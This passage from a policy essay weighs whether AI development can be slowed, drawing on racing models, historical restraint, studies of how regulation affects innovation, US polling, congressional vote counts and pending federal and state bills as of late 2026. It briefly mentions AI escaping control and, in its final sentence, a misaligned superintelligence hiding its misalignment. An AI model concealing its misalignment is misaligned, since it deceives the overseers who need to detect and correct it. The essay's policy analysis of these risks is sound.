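Grace invented these numbers to illustrate the argument, and the lower threshold depends heavily on her assumption that extinction is no worse for a player than defeat. If extinction were ten times as bad as defeat, that threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, and players would have good reason to hold back together at much lower levels of risk. The argument about strategic prizes is therefore strongest for people who think living under a rival's superintelligence would be almost as bad as extinction. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because the loss from extinction cancels out once the rival builds,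 as the damage does in Tan's model.

In a more detailed model by Grace, one side puts all its effort into speed, and AI that escapes control has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Even then, the other side does best to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. Grace admits that the model is probably not very good. It also assumes that a reckless rival would use the safety research, which is far from certain.

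### The cases that people forget

Famous precedents are a biased sample, since far fewer people study attempts at restraint that failed within a month because nobody joined. Grace has written a long study of Asilomar, for example, and the historian Luis Campos told Michigan Public that it has become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways.

Suppose people have tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 20. If historians write about half the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers will find 10 successes and 8 failures. Restraint will seem to work 56% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

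The historical record can also undercount successful restraint. A funding agency's quiet refusal to support a dangerous project may leave no trace, whereas a broken treaty is widely reported. Grace's list has the opposite bias, because she looked for technologies that people had slowed and did not count those they had tried and failed to slow.

Secret cheating makes the record look better than it is. In 1985 a historian might well have counted the biological weapons treaty as a success. A treaty's effect is also hard to measure, since many countries that signed the nuclear nonproliferation treaty may never have wanted a bomb. Five cases can suggest what makes restraint easier, but not how likely an AI treaty would be to hold.

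### What ordinary regulation does to innovation

Economists can partly avoid this problem by studying thousands of companies, including obscure ones. In France, a company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this rule to study 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007. Larger companies were generally more likely to patent, but the share that did so dropped just below 50 employees, as if companies were avoiding growth that would make them reach 50.

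To test this explanation, the three economists studied how companies responded when foreign demand for their products rose. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules cut innovation by 5.7%. If frontier AI slowed by the same percentage, Gan's 18-month race would take about 19 months.

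Even that probably overstates the effect on the leaders, because the sample left out the largest French companies and only minor inventions declined. A company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to pursue an invention big enough to justify the extra costs. AI laws with thresholds could similarly discourage a small developer from growing past the limit while barely affecting one already far above it.

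The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and seems to have had a much larger effect on new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and cut new app releases by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so the law also kept out apps that people would have wanted.

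Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) raised a strong objection to the working paper, which had not been peer-reviewed. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and its store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop in its total number of apps. This seriously weakens the estimate for apps that left the market. The estimate for new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the law covers developers anywhere who handle the data of people in the EU, so the study had no good comparison group of unaffected apps.

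Established companies seem to have coped much better. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies outside the EU by how much they sold to European consumers. After the law took effect, profits at the more exposed technology companies were 2.1% lower, but sales did not change, and the effect on profits faded within about a year. Smaller companies appeared to suffer most. Frey and Presidente caution that something other than the law could explain the results. They also found more patents in technologies related to the law, so regulation can redirect innovation as well as reduce it.

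Some of the largest companies may even have gained on their competitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) covers more than 27,000 leading websites and their outside technology suppliers, such as advertising companies. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook increased their shares. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

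None of these studies measures how fast the best technology in a field advances, but they suggest that ordinary regulation mainly holds back newcomers, because a big company can hire more lawyers and spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Having fewer challengers might help a little in stopping a race, but the leaders would continue at nearly the same speed. A rule that withholds permission can restrain large companies too. When American regulators banned trials of strep A vaccines, even a large drug company could not get around the ban by hiring more lawyers.

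## Public opinion and the path to enactment

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and in January 2027 Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress. But Donald Trump opposes a slowdown, and he can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. The rules most likely to pass despite his opposition would do little to slow American developers.

### What Americans tell pollsters

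The best-known poll is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 American adults in late September and early October. Respondents were asked how companies should develop "superhuman AI", and 64% chose one of the two most cautious answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% said developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible.

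*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the same percentage for a different question. In September 2026, the pollster AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. 64% said it was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. Even among Republicans, 54% said it was too fast.

Other pollsters asked people to weigh safety against speed. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the survey to April and May 2025. In autumn 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people how fast AI should develop. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين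 يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted a pause until someone could assess the safety of powerful systems, 47% wanted slower development, 14% the current pace and 5% a faster one.

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system.

### Why the percentages are less solid than they look

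Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which makes the other answer sound like removing existing protections. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone who mainly fears leaks of personal data would give the same answer as someone who fears superintelligence. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

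Few people have a settled view of superintelligence, so Bryson Gillette described it to respondents before asking for their opinions. The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. It also said many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which may have made respondents more cautious. They then rated several policies separately, and some supported contradictory policies. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

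Some poll sponsors want particular laws. The Future of Life Institute published the Bryson Gillette poll alongside its own call for a prohibition. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, an advocate from the AI Policy Network cites "our polling" as a reason to pass AI legislation now. Even with accurate results, sponsors can influence the impression a poll gives by choosing the questions and publicising the most helpful answers. But polls for news organisations also find large majorities for caution. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 80% of 1,002 registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question about the 2023 pause and found 51% support, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's versions. That difference could matter in a close vote, but the pause still had majority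 support.

#### Slowing down and staying ahead

Americans also want to stay ahead of China, which is hard to do while slowing down. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. A country with a long lead could slow down and stay ahead for a while. A treaty that also slowed China would let it do so for longer, but voters in the Fox poll split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. About six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone.

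Opponents of a speed limit would probably campaign on China. In 2024, America's New Majority Project asked people about the pace of AI development before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership in the field. Support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 percentage points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits.

#### How much voters care

A politician can safely ignore a popular view if few people base their votes on it. In November, the cost of living and government corruption were among voters' top concerns, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against Republicans.

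An NBC exit poll seems to suggest that AI mattered more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But many people oppose data centres because of their water use and their effect on electricity bills, and those people don't necessarily want slower AI development.

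### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If everyone votes and every Democrat supports the bill, the sponsors need this many Republicans:

| Step | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the bill | 4 (for 60 votes) | None (for 218 votes) |
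| Override a veto | 11 (for 67 votes) | Up to 31 (for 290 votes) |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action. Finding 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, would be much harder. Wiblin fears that sponsors would have to weaken a bill until it was no longer very useful.

Trump could also change his mind. He says he opposes a slowdown because it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A verified agreement with China would largely remove that objection. Public pressure may be less effective. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he handles AI, but he cannot run for president again. Republicans who face voters in 2028 have more reason to worry about that disapproval.

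#### Ways round a veto

A president must accept or reject a bill as a whole, so if Congress attaches an AI rule to the annual defence bill or a government funding bill, Trump can block the rule only by blocking everything else in the bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties want chip restrictions in the 2027 defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. This could give the United States more time for a slowdown, but it would not slow any American developer. A limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to attach, because party leaders want the defence bill to pass and would probably drop a provision that put it at risk.

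Congress could also pass measures so popular that a veto would fail. Wiblin suggests protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports and better security against the theft of model weights. The security measure could slow development directly if, as he proposes, companies had to secure their models before training more powerful ones. But a company could meet that requirement without learning how to control a superintelligence, so the delay might be short.

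Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Committees could make executives say under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they are using. Regulators would need this information before they could set a limit. A Senate majority can also reject nominees whose views on AI it dislikes.

Democrats also face obstacles within their own party. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority.

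### Whether federal law would be a floor or a ceiling

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further. If Congress passed a ceiling that did not limit the pace of AI development, California could not limit it either, and developers would face fewer constraints than if Congress had done nothing.

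The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026, came close to this. For three years, it would have let states regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States therefore could not have imposed a waiting period or a compute cap. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months. Those duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, even if no one had found a way to control superintelligence.

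Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

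Supporters of a ceiling have a reasonable complaint about differing state laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a "patchwork" of them could disrupt innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A single strict federal limit would also be simpler to enforce than several state limits that measured different things, and companies might accept one in exchange for relief from state laws. If Congress gives them that relief in exchange for audits alone, it will have less to offer when it wants a speed limit.

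States may act first. After the November elections, Democrats will have 30 governors, and they won full control of six more state governments. Wiblin wants California to take big steps until Congress can act. A California limit could apply to several frontier developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based there. A company could train its models in another state, so the law would have to cover any developer that does business in California. Developers would probably challenge such a law in court.

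### The bills, and who is lobbying

Only Bernie Sanders's two measures would hold back American developers as a group, and one of them, a moratorium on data centres, would do so only indirectly.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it limit speed or capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Published in September | Yes, through a pause and then a permanent ban |
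| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders) | Draft | Indirectly, by limiting new computing power |
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Pending in the Senate | No, but it requires testing before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Trahan) | Trahan is rewriting it | No, but it adds audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Draft from June | No, and it would block state limits for three years |
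| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Blackburn) | Draft from March | No |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875 | Candidate for the defence bill | Only in China |

Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft would also require audits for political bias. Parekh says Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress. Amodei's speed limit is still a proposal to lawmakers.

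All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. Trahan and Sanders will then have friendlier committees but will lose some time.

Technology companies have lobbied on both sides. Broadband Breakfast reports that major firms want a federal law that overrides state laws. Trump tried to help them in December 2025 with an executive order that threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to override state laws without a federal replacement, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Bullock's criticism suggests, though, that Anthropic's lobbyists may ask for less than its chief executive does in his essays. Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists since the election, and Huang is due to testify before Congress in December.

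The watchdog Tech Oversight Project wants hearings with technology executives. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to stop companies from deploying models that pose catastrophic risks. That power would not cover models that companies use only internally.

Companies that lobby for regulation also face public suspicion. In Verasight's survey, 43% said industry-drafted rules are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protect the public. Opponents can use that suspicion against Amodei's plan even if the plan would cost Anthropic money.

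### Whether a law could come in time

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. California's SB 53 took only about a year from introduction to taking effect, but the state had spent much of 2024 on a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

If a federal speed limit has to wait for the next president, it cannot become law for about 25 months. At twice the earlier pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, developers would make more than four years' worth of progress in that time. The race Gan models takes only 18 months. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, a law in 2029 might still come early enough.

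#### What a severe incident might change

Wiblin guesses that Congress will not override Trump until another incident shocks people at least as much as the attack on Hugging Face did. An AI could interrupt services ordinary people use or, at worst, cause a pandemic. Wiblin expects that the public would then rally around a simple demand to ban superintelligence, and that lawmakers who know little about AI would suddenly have to write the law. He therefore wants specialists to draft good bills now.

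Congress can act quickly after a shock. The Patriot Act, which gave the American government wider surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A new group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to help Congress respond to AI incidents by quickly finding out what caused them. It has more than two dozen members from both parties.

Shocking events often fail to produce laws, even popular ones. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. Four months after the shooting, a measure to require them failed in the Senate because it got 54 votes and needed 60.

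After the attack on Hugging Face, the federal government opened investigations and reached a voluntary accord, but by early December it had passed no new law to limit AI development. A worse incident might lead to stricter rules against hacking without slowing AI development. Politicians might also conclude that the United States must build safer AI before China builds dangerous AI, which is close to the reasoning in Tan's model. There may be no warning if, as Wiblin fears, a misaligned superintelligence can hide its misalignment.
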